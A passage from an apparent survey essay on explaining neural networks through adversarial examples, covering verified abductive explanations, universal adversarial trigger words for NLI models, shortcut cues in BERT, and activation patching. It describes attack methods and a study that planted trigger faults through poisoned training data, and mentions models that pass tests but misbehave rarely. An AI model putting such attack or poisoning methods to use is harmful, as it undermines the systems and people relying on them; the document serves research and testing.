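The size of the allowed change also determines how long the explanations are. If each word can lower the total by 0.5, the only abductive explanation contains no words. At 0.7 there are four explanations of one word each, at 1 there are six of two words, at 1.5 there are four of three words, and at 2.5 there is a single explanation of four words. Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the allowed change grows, but this example contradicts that, since the number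 falls from six to four and then to one.

### Using an attack tool to compute explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva use the link between attacks and explanations to compute an abductive explanation with a tool that searches for adversarial examples. The procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After it frees a feature, the tool searches for an adversarial example that changes only free features. If the tool finds one, the procedure fixes the feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free. The procedure runs one search per feature.

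If each word in the four-word review can lower the total by 1, working from left to right frees "slow" and "but" and keeps "gorgeous" and "film", while working from right to left keeps "slow" and "but". Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only one could be badly misled about the classifier.

The tool must let the user hold features fixed, report only genuine adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. Ordinary attacks fail the last requirement because they can miss an adversarial example that exists. The procedure therefore needs a verifier, a program that can prove no adversarial example exists. When the verifier runs out of time on a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva keep that feature fixed. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be longer than necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore separates features for which the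 verifier found an adversarial example from those it could not decide. An undecided feature may be in the explanation only because the verifier was too weak, so its inclusion is poor evidence about the model.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a similar procedure for images and keeps each counterexample that the verifier finds. Without extra computation, this gives every pixel in the explanation a counterfactual, an altered image in which that pixel and some pixels outside the explanation have changed and the network gives a different answer. The search order affects the size of the explanation, so *VERIX* ranks the pixels by how sensitive the output is to each.

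### Optimal robust explanations for text

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, applied this approach to networks that label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. For a text *t* with embeddings *x* and a network *M*, they look for the set of words *E* that solves

min over *E*: sum of *C*(*w*) for all *w* in *E*, subject to *M*(*x′*) = *M*(*x*) for every *x′* in *B*_E(*t*)

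Here *C*(*w*) is a cost that the user assigns to each word. *B*_E(*t*) contains every input that keeps the words in *E* and moves the embedding of each other word within an allowed region. If all words cost the same, the solution is the shortest robust explanation. They use two kinds of region:

- The ε-ball contains every point within distance ε of the word's embedding.
- The nearest-neighbour box is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the *k* words closest to the original.

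The ball comes from research on images, where a small shift makes a pixel slightly brighter or darker. A small shift of an embedding has no such plain meaning. The box is easier to interpret, because a guarantee over the box covers every combination of the *k* substitutes. But the box also contains points that are not the embedding of any word, so a failure inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

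La Malfa and colleagues limit the changes because unlimited ones usually make the whole text the only explanation. Even small changes can do this. At ε = 0.1, the shortest explanation for the ten-word review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" is the entire review. Fixing any nine of its words doesn't guarantee the verdict, so moving the embedding of the remaining word by 0.1 can flip it, even if that word is "of" or "the". This is useful to know about the network's robustness, but hardly anyone would accept it as the reason for the verdict.

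### The hitting-set algorithm

One of their two algorithms uses the duality directly:

1. Choose the cheapest set of words that hits every counterexample found so far. At the start this is the empty set.
2. Ask a verifier whether fixing these words guarantees the decision.
3. If it does, stop. Otherwise record which words the verifier's counterexample changed and return to step 1.

Every robust explanation must include at least one word from every counterexample, so the first set that passes the check is also optimal. On the four-word review, where each word can lower the total by 1, the empty set fails because changing "slow", "but" and "gorgeous" flips the verdict. The algorithm might then try each of those words alone, and each failure adds another three-word counterexample. No single word is in all four counterexamples, so the fifth candidate is a pair, and any pair passes.

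Finding a minimum-weight hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often failed to finish, so they added attacks that change as few words as possible, because a counterexample with fewer changed words rules out more candidates. These attacks cut the time for "insanely hilarious!" from 88 to 9 seconds. Their other algorithm searches for the largest set of words that can vary without changing the decision. It took 0.44 seconds on one review, compared with 10 for the hitting-set algorithm with attacks, but 931 seconds on a tweet, compared with 159.

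La Malfa and colleagues tested 40 texts of up to 100 words from each of three datasets. Their networks had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters, and each embedding had only five numbers. Many explanations were short and matched the text's sentiment. Less accurate networks sometimes produced explanations with words such as "film" and "and", which they attribute to the classifier's shortcomings. That is plausible, but the four-word review shows that irrelevant words can also enter an explanation because the allowed changes are small.

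The same caution applies to their use of explanations to find errors. One network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation included "not". They conclude that the network treated "not" as a sign of a negative review instead of combining it with "dreadful". The explanation is consistent with this, but a word's presence in a guaranteeing set doesn't show whether it made the network more or less likely to choose that label.

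### Testing for bias

La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if it depends on protected words, such as the names of people in a film review. They use the algorithm to search for an explanation that excludes these words, and if none exists, they count the decision as biased.

If some robust explanation avoids the names, then fixing every word except the names must also guarantee the decision. The algorithm therefore fails to find such an explanation exactly when some allowed change to the names alone flips the decision, so a failure means that the decision is sensitive to the names.

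The seriousness of the result depends on which changes are allowed. In one example, a review that mentions the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor, each free word could move within a box around its 375 nearest neighbours. Most of the other experiments used boxes of 15 or 25. The 375 words nearest to a name probably include many that are not names, and some of these may carry sentiment because the embeddings came from training on sentiment. A flipped decision would then show that the network responds to the name's replacement, which is weaker evidence that the name itself influenced the original decision. Allowing only other names as substitutes would test bias better.

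### Comparison with Anchors

Anchors, an explanation method from 2018, also looks for a set of words that keeps the decision stable, but only with high probability. It uses a language model to replace the other words at random, and a set's precision is the share of these altered texts that get the same decision. La Malfa and colleagues checked whether high-precision anchors were also robust explanations. They used boxes of 15 neighbours for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional networks, which process adjacent words together.

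| Network | Texts | Average precision | Anchors that guarantee the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

With 40 texts in a sample, 12.5 percent is only five anchors, but the gap between the last two columns is far too large to be due to chance. Those columns correspond to the random and worst-case measures of robustness, which can differ this much. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was never meant to provide such guarantees. Some of the failures may also involve points in a box that don't correspond to any real word.

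Their algorithm can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it a robust explanation. The repaired version is better for a reader who needs assurance that no substitution in the box will change the decision. But the original anchor may be more useful for learning how the network usually classifies such reviews, because random replacements drawn from a language model are closer to ordinary text.

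### Scoring a set of words by the smallest successful attack

A guarantee either holds or fails, so it can't show that one set of words is slightly better than another. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, use a graded measure instead. For a set of features *S*, they define

ε*(*S*) = min ‖*δ*‖ such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *δ* is zero outside *S*

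ε* is the size of the smallest attack that flips the prediction by changing only the features in *S*. The assumption is that small changes to important features can flip a prediction, while changes to unimportant ones have less effect when the important ones stay fixed. A good explanation should therefore have a low ε* for the features it highlights and a high ε* for all the others. The first condition is a loose form of necessity and the second a loose form of sufficiency.

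Some methods use small adversarial perturbations to avoid having to "remove" a feature. Many other methods remove a pixel by setting it to black, which makes pixels that were already black look unimportant. An explanation of a picture of a dark dog may then leave out the dog. Adversarial perturbations instead change the input slightly in the direction that most harms the model's prediction, so they don't need a reference value such as black.

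For the linear score *w*·*x* + *b* that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, the smallest attack on *S* has size |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*_S‖, where *w*_S contains the weights of the features in *S*. With *w* = (3, 4) and a score of −5, an attacker needs to change the first feature alone by 1.67, the second alone by 1.25, or both together by a combined length of 1. The ranking of features depends only on their weights, so a feature can come first even if its value is zero and it contributes nothing to the score.

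Hsieh and colleagues regard this as an advantage. Their explanation of a handwritten 7 includes black pixels that would make it look like another digit if they were white. Wu and colleagues' explanations also include background pixels. This makes sense for digits, since a 7 is partly defined by where there is no ink. In the small classifier, though, the same approach would highlight the absence of "zx".

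### Results on text and images

Hsieh and colleagues build an explanation by adding one feature at a time. Testing each candidate alone would miss pairs like "awful" and "terrible", so their method, Greedy-AS, estimates how much each candidate helps on average when it joins a random group of other candidates. Greedy-AS estimates ε* with a standard attack because verifiers were too slow and often gave loose estimates. An attack gives only an upper bound on ε*, so a set may look robust because the attack was weak.

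They tested each method on a classifier that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic, averaged the results over 100 examples, and scored the method by the area under the curve of those results plotted against the number of highlighted words.

| Method | Attacks on highlighted words (lower is better) | Attacks on the other words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 |
| Plain gradient | 2.91 | 1.97 |
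| Leave one out | 4.04 | 1.74 |
| Random order | 7.64 | 1.71 |

Greedy-AS gets the best scores, but it optimises them directly. The plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, is more interesting because it does well without being designed for the test. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this is because it needs no reference value. Another possible reason, based on the straight-line formula, is that both methods rank features by local sensitivity and coincide when the score is a straight line.

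Hsieh and colleagues also used tests that replace words with random embeddings. Greedy-AS again did better than the other methods on text, though only narrowly when the tester kept the highlighted words and replaced the rest. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, another method, SHAP, did better than Greedy-AS in the test that removes highlighted pixels. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP had found "adversarial artifacts", pixels that are easy to exploit but carry no meaning. They acknowledge that Greedy-AS also selects the regions most open to attack, but argue from example images that those regions can still be meaningful. If so, the evidence that the pixels are meaningful comes from people looking at the images rather than from the size of the attack.

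*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that the altered inputs in such tests may still be off-distribution. Smaller changes than deletion may reduce this problem, but an attack searches specifically for directions in which the model responds badly.

### How large a network current methods can handle

In 2019, exact methods could explain networks with about 20 units. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva explained networks with 300 units, but these were aircraft collision avoidance networks with only five input features. They allowed up to 4,800 seconds for each check.

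The basic procedure is slow because it checks features one after another. Checking them separately and then freeing all the safe ones together would be faster, but it can give a false guarantee, as it would for "awful" and "terrible". *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) safely frees features in groups by enclosing the network's output between straight-line bounds. The bounds give each feature a worst-case contribution, and a group is safe to free if its contributions add up to no more than the decision's margin. In the four-word review the margin is 2.5, so the method can free two words that can each lower the total by 1, but not three.

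The bounds become loose when many features can change at once. FAME therefore first limits how many features may change, frees as many as it can, and recomputes the bounds. It can then pass the remaining features to VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier and is a faster successor to the program by Wu and colleagues. Compared with VeriX+ alone, this combination reduced the average explanation from 160 to 114 of 784 pixels on a small network for handwritten digits, and the time from 57 to 34 seconds. On one of the four networks tested, however, the combination gave longer explanations.

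Boumazouza and colleagues also tried ResNet-2B, an image network whose largest layer has about 100,000 weights. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed fewer than 6 of 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. They report that the full procedure freed only 241 on average, which is puzzling because its extra step should only free more. With either number, the explanation contains more than half of the image, so a person would struggle to learn much from it. The explanation also holds only for very small changes, of at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels.

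More recent work extends these methods, but not to current language models. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network's internal states to explain deep networks that earlier logic-based techniques could not handle, but its experiments are a proof of concept. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer by proving properties of a circuit, a subset of a model's components said to carry out a particular task, in a network the size of GPT-2. The task is closing quotation marks, the circuit has three connections, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts. To make the proof possible, the researchers removed part of the network's normal processing and replaced some attention heads with short programs. They say they are not attempting to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

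*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) uses language models to produce explanations, rather than explaining the models' own decisions. The models query an exact checker to find minimal guaranteeing sets for hidden yes-or-no rules, which are simple enough for a program to list every correct answer.

The standard procedure would be very hard to scale to a modern language model. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would need 2,000 checks for a single abductive explanation, and each check is a proof about a network with billions of weights. The tester would also have to define what counts as the same decision when the output is a long answer. Without a verifier, a tester can still test a proposed explanation by searching for changes to the other words that alter the answer. Finding one proves that the chosen words do not guarantee the answer, but failed searches, however many, do not prove that they do.

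## The view that adversarial examples expose features the model uses

When an attack succeeds, we learn at least that this altered input fools the model. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argues that knowing this is already a kind of interpretation, though perhaps not a rich one. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described attacks and interpretability (the attempt to understand how models produce their outputs) as "inextricably connected", and drew four links between them:

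1. Networks that resist attacks better are easier to interpret, and vice versa.
2. Interpretability tools can help people design adversarial examples, which is a good way of testing the tools.
3. Adversarial examples, used in the right way, are themselves interpretability tools.
4. Some models might behave well in every test but misbehave in rare circumstances. The two methods best equipped to deal with them are reverse-engineering a model's internal computation and training it to withstand perturbations of its activations.

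Filan gave the example of Go. Researchers trained programs to beat the strongest Go-playing models. These programs play badly in general, but a decent human player can watch one and copy its strategy. Casper agreed that a player who can do this has understood something about the losing model.

Casper values interpretability mainly for finding and fixing bugs, and a sensitivity claim is often enough for that. An engineer would want to know that "zx" makes every verdict positive, even if no ordinary review contains it. To explain a model's ordinary decisions, we also need to know whether the attack exploits something the model uses on ordinary inputs. Researchers have debated this since 2019 as the question of whether adversarial examples are features or bugs.

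### Two ways to turn a dog into a frog

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody can see the difference, and a classifier now labels it "frog". The change may have added a faint pattern that is more common in pictures of frogs, or it may have exploited a quirk of this network that has nothing to do with frogs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the first possibility. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is

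- useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero.
- robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input.

Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.9 falls to 0.4, so it still points to the correct class and is robust. One with an average of 0.2 falls to −0.3, so it helps on ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack.

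In their model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to classify the input. Such a classifier can't be sensitive to a useful feature without also using it, because the weight an attacker exploits also affects the score of every ordinary image. The string "zx" is different because it doesn't help distinguish ordinary good reviews from bad ones.

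This suggests a way to revise premise 3, the step from sensitivity to reliance. The revised premise is that sensitivity to a feature is evidence of reliance if the feature also helps to predict the answer on ordinary inputs. This is less certain to hold for a real network, which might respond to a pattern only when an attacker makes it stronger than it ever is in ordinary images.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

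To find out whether attacks exploit useful features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "frog" for every dog.
3. Search for a small change that makes the classifier output the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class, so that what still looks like a dog now has the label "frog".
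5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the changed images alone.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the changes exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new classifier would learn nothing from them about real frogs. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on two image collections. Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
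|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most impressive. If every dog is labeled "frog" in training, a classifier that learned only from what people can see would call ordinary dogs frogs and get nearly every test image wrong.

The fixed rule also addresses an objection to the random version. With random targets, the attack may add faint traces of features that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that under the fixed rule these traces can't explain the accuracy, because the visible features point to the wrong class. The result also held up when Crawford,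 Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 percent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones.

Engstrom and colleagues describe the question as one of "sensitivity vs reliance" and conclude that models rely on these features. The experiment shows that the changes contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images, and that the first classifier responds to them. But it shows dependence on the patterns only for the second classifier, which had little else to learn from. To measure how much the first one needs them, we would have to remove them and measure how much accuracy it loses.

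Some indirect evidence for this view comes from Crawford and colleagues, who trained a network to resist attacks, which discourages it from using fragile patterns. It classified 87.8 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1 percent for a standard network. We would expect this gap if the standard network gets part of its accuracy from fragile patterns, but training against attacks could also lower accuracy for other reasons.

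### Attacks that exploit only quirks

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples of the other kind. A standard attack on a classifier *f* looks for a small change to the image *x* that makes the loss *L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) small, where *t* is the target class. The loss measures how far the classifier is from giving that answer. Nakkiran's attack instead minimises

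*L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average over *i* of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*)

where *y* is the correct class and the *f*ᵢ are ten other classifiers, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The added term keeps these ten classifiers giving the correct answer. The attack therefore has to avoid any pattern that they all associate with frogs and find something peculiar to *f*.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets. The first two columns show how often each attack fooled *f* and how often it fooled a freshly trained classifier. The last two show how a classifier trained on the changed images labelled ordinary images.

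| Attack | Fools *f* | Fools a fresh classifier | Gives the correct label | Gives the label the fixed rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

After training on Nakkiran's examples, the new classifier labeled about three quarters of ordinary dog images as frogs, or made the equivalent mistake for other classes. It had learned from the visible dog and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

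Both attacks fool the original network almost every time, so a tester can't tell from an attack's success alone whether it exploited a feature or a bug. This is a real-network counterpart of "zx" and counts against premise 3 as stated.

The row for the standard attack is also less favourable to the feature view than the original experiment was. The new classifier followed the visible content 40.4 percent of the time and the hidden patterns 23.7 percent. With a different limit on the size of the change, it followed the hidden patterns more often, by 33.2 to 27.3 percent. Engstrom and colleagues report that classifiers trained with fixed targets learn the hidden patterns better than the visible ones, but Nakkiran's results suggest that this depends on the attack.

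Nakkiran also showed that bugs can arise when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. On this task, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it fit almost every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer for nearly all test images after a change of 0.01.

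Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would leave the fragile but useful features in place, and Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict that.

### How common each kind is

Nakkiran holds that the standard attack finds features and that a deliberate search can find bugs. Crawford and colleagues show that this is only partly right. They trained four more copies of a network from different starting weights and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in that output between two ordinary images of the classes involved. A score near 1 means the attack changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it barely changes their output.

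For a standard network on CIFAR-10, 64.3 percent of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. The share fell to 39.6 percent at three levels, 14.5 percent at five and 0.2 percent at eight. So the smallest attacks mostly exploit bugs, even though the attacker wasn't looking for them. This is a problem for anyone who explains a decision by the smallest change that flips it, because smaller changes are more likely to exploit bugs.

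Their results also suggest a check that takes little compute. They flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the attacked images, as they had done with ordinary images during training. After these changes, images from a large standard attack kept the target label 95.1 percent of the time, while 85.7 percent of those made with Nakkiran's method returned to their correct label. A tester could discard attacks that lose the target label in this way before drawing conclusions about what a model uses.

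Training can apparently also remove many of a network's bugs while leaving its useful features about as fragile. One method, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains a network to do well even under small changes to its weights. At three brightness levels, it reduced the share of low-scoring attacks from 39.6 to 16.2 percent. But the smallest change that altered the useful features stayed the same, at about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

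Even when an attack exploits a feature, people may not be able to say what the feature is. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on fragile patterns, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. Casper called such patterns "the enemy of interpretability" for the same reason. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues, however, that some fragile features are entangled with ones that people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they look.

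### Bees, flies and traffic lights

One way round this problem is to search only for attacks that people can describe. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjust the internal activations of an image generator instead of individual pixels. This produces a patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph and tends to contain recognisable shapes. They optimise the patch over many photographs and positions so that it can't depend on the details of one image.

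In one case, Casper and colleagues searched for patches that would make a network label bees as flies, and the patches they found contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network labels a bee with colourful balls as a fly, but the patches might have worked because of some other pattern that nobody had noticed. To test the hypothesis, they pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's label changed from bee, with 55 percent confidence, to fly, with 97 percent confidence.

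The second step makes this more than an attack. A picture of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern as a generated patch, so its success supports the description in terms of coloured circles. That success also shows that the researchers understood the weakness well enough to exploit it by hand.

The evidence is still thin. For most of these attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted picture had the largest effect. They describe this part of the work as a proof of concept. The result supports only the claim that the network is sensitive to coloured circles next to bees. One could test whether it relies on coloured circles to recognise flies by removing round, colourful objects from ordinary photographs of flies and seeing whether its confidence falls.

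### Can people find a fault that someone has planted?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested such methods on an image network with 12 known faults, which they had planted by adding misleading examples to its training data. Some faults were triggered by a small inserted picture, such as a smiley face, others by a visual style, such as wood grain, and others by an object that occurs naturally in photographs. A fork, for example, made the network more likely to label the image as a cicada.

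Nine tools then generated images meant to reveal each trigger, without access to photographs that contained it. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. Seven of the tools came from earlier work, and of these the feature-level attacks did best on average. The two new tools were variants of the feature-level attacks. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the faults that involved style.

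Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, so the methods only had to highlight it. Most struggled to beat a simple program that marks the edges of objects.

This is good evidence that adversarial search can reveal associations that other tools miss. It is weaker evidence about ordinary decisions, because most planted triggers resemble "zx" in that they strongly affect the network but never appear in normal photographs. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks learn planted faults unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

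### One word that defeats a sentence classifier

All the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, and it may not carry over to language. An attacker can change a pixel by an invisible amount but has to replace or insert whole tokens in a text. This makes attacks on text easier to notice and to read.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for single words that would fool a classifier on almost any input. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They searched for the word that caused the most errors when added to the front of every hypothesis.

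Trying every word on every example would be slow, so the search approximates the loss as a linear function of the word's embedding. If *e* is the embedding of the current word and *g* is the average gradient of the loss for the desired wrong answer, the search picks the word whose embedding *e′* minimises (*e′* − *e*)·*g*. It then repeats this step with new batches of examples.

The table shows the accuracy of three networks on pairs where the correct answer was "entailment". The search used only the first two networks.

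| Word added to the hypothesis | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| "sad" | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| "championship" | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Wallace and colleagues then compared the trigger words with the training data, a collection of sentence pairs called SNLI. They ranked words by

PMI = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) *p*(label)) ]

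which is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. If a third of all pairs were contradictions, but nine in ten of those containing a certain word were, its PMI with "contradiction" would be log 2.7. The word "nobody" ranked highest.

They also worked in the reverse direction, choosing the words with the highest PMI for "contradiction" without any adversarial search and adding them to entailed hypotheses. DA's accuracy on these pairs fell to 2.3 percent with "no", 1.5 percent with "tv" and 3.8 percent with "naked". So the attack pointed to a regularity in the data that could also be used to find new attacks.

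This supports a reliance claim much better than an isolated attack would. The networks are sensitive to these words, and the words also predict the label on ordinary examples, so they meet the condition that "zx" fails. The result for "nobody" is slightly weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers, because putting "nobody" or "no" in front of a sentence can change the correct answer. "Championship" and "tv" are better evidence because they don't negate anything.

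A more recent paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), trained a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, on SNLI. The model scored 89.4 percent with both sentences and 61.6 percent with only the hypothesis, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same answer. The hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the answer, but a model that sees nothing else has to use them. We need other evidence, such as the trigger words, to show that a model with access to both sentences also uses these clues.

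Trigger words were much less effective on pairs whose correct answer was "contradiction", where they lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and one fixed word can't increase that overlap.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used a set of examples called HANS to test whether models rely on word overlap and similar shortcuts to judge entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. Four models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, mostly scored below 10 percent on examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so scores this low suggest that the models were using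 the shortcuts rather than guessing.

### BERT and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, began with a result that seemed too good. In the task they studied, a model reads a claim and a reason and has to choose which of two further statements connects them. One example, slightly reworded, is:

- Claim: Google's monopoly is not harmful.
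- Reason: Nobody is forced to use Google.
- Option 1: Other search engines do not send their users on to Google.
- Option 2: Every other search engine sends its users on to Google.

The first option is correct, but choosing it for the right reason requires some knowledge of search engines and monopolies. BERT's best run scored 77 percent, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

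Niven and Kao found that certain words in the options helped predict the correct answer. The most useful, "not", appeared in just one of the two options in 64 percent of the examples, and choosing that option was correct 61 percent of the time. But "not" explains little of BERT's score by itself. In the test set, where the cue was weaker, choosing the option with "not" and guessing on the other examples would score only about 52 percent. If BERT was exploiting cues, it must have combined many of them.

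Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the options alone, without the claim or the reason. Although the task no longer made sense, BERT's best run scored 71 percent. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, which together account for the difference from 77 percent. They conclude that cues account for all of BERT's performance.

This sum uses only the best of 20 runs, which makes it less convincing. The median score was 67.5 percent with the options alone, but 57.4 percent with the reason added and 50.3 percent with the claim added. Training on 1,210 examples was unstable, so small differences between best runs are weak evidence.

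In their next experiment, which gives much stronger evidence, Niven and Kao added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For instance, when the claim becomes that Google's monopoly is harmful, the second option becomes the correct one. Each option is now correct once and wrong once, so a model that uses only the options must score 50 percent. BERT, trained on the original data, had a median score of 50.5 percent on the balanced set and a best score of 53.3 percent.

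If BERT still answered about 71 percent of the original questions correctly, which was its median before, it must have answered only about 30 percent of the negated ones correctly. This would happen if it usually chose the same option whatever the claim was. So this test reveals a model that is too robust, because its answer stays the same when a change to the claim should reverse it.

Redundant evidence can't explain this result, because negating the claim changes the correct answer, and a model that understood the argument would have to change its choice. In the soup review, redundant evidence misled the tester because the review was still negative without "awful", so the classifier was right to keep its verdict. The altered examples are also ordinary English sentences, and many of the negated claims already occurred elsewhere in the dataset, so odd inputs are unlikely to explain the failure.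 The test therefore supports a general claim about how BERT handled this task.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in these language experiments were small by current standards, and researchers trained each one for a single task on a single dataset whose regularities they could count. The models' failures are weak evidence about whether a current language model takes the same shortcuts.

There is some evidence that newer models take similar shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concludes that language models rely on links between the grammatical form of a text and its subject area. A model that has learned such a link can do well when a sentence pattern appears with its usual subject and worse when it appears with another. The researchers did not test reasoning models, and they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these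 models were trained on the dataset containing the links.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 misleading associations. Even the best models of the time often relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with associations they had not seen before, but reduced their overall performance. This study is closer to current practice than the bee and traffic light examples, but it also concerns images. For text alone, *Brittlebench* measured sensitivity to rewording, which doesn't establish that any model used a particular shortcut.

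The uncertainty over GPT-4o and Llama 4 reflects a general problem with this approach. Wallace and colleagues could argue that a model relied on the words it was sensitive to because they could check those trigger words against the training data. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial model, so they may find a word that changes its answers without knowing whether that word was ever a useful clue.

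A balanced test like Niven and Kao's requires only matched questions with different correct answers, so we can run it without access to the training data. If a model's score falls to chance on such a test, we learn which part of the question it ignores, but not which cues it uses instead.

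## The view that changing internal activations shows which components matter

Anyone with access to a model's activations can look directly for the cues it uses, for instance by finding a component whose activation rises and falls with the sentiment of a review. A component can be a whole layer, an MLP or an attention head (one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer). The main reason for intervening inside a model is that a correlation alone can't show that a component affects the output, because later parts of the model may not use the information it carries. If replacing the component's activation changes the output, the component must have some causal effect on it.

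### Removing and replacing components

Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Like deleting a word from a sentence, this can put the rest of the model in a state that ordinary inputs never produce. Patching instead uses a value that the component took on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this example:

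1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activation.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component with the saved activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Researchers also use patching to repair damage. They corrupt a text, restore one component to its activation on the clean text, and compute

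recovery = 100 × (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, if a model's error is 4 on the clean text, 8 on the corrupted text and 7 after patching a component, the patch reverses 25 percent of the increase in error.

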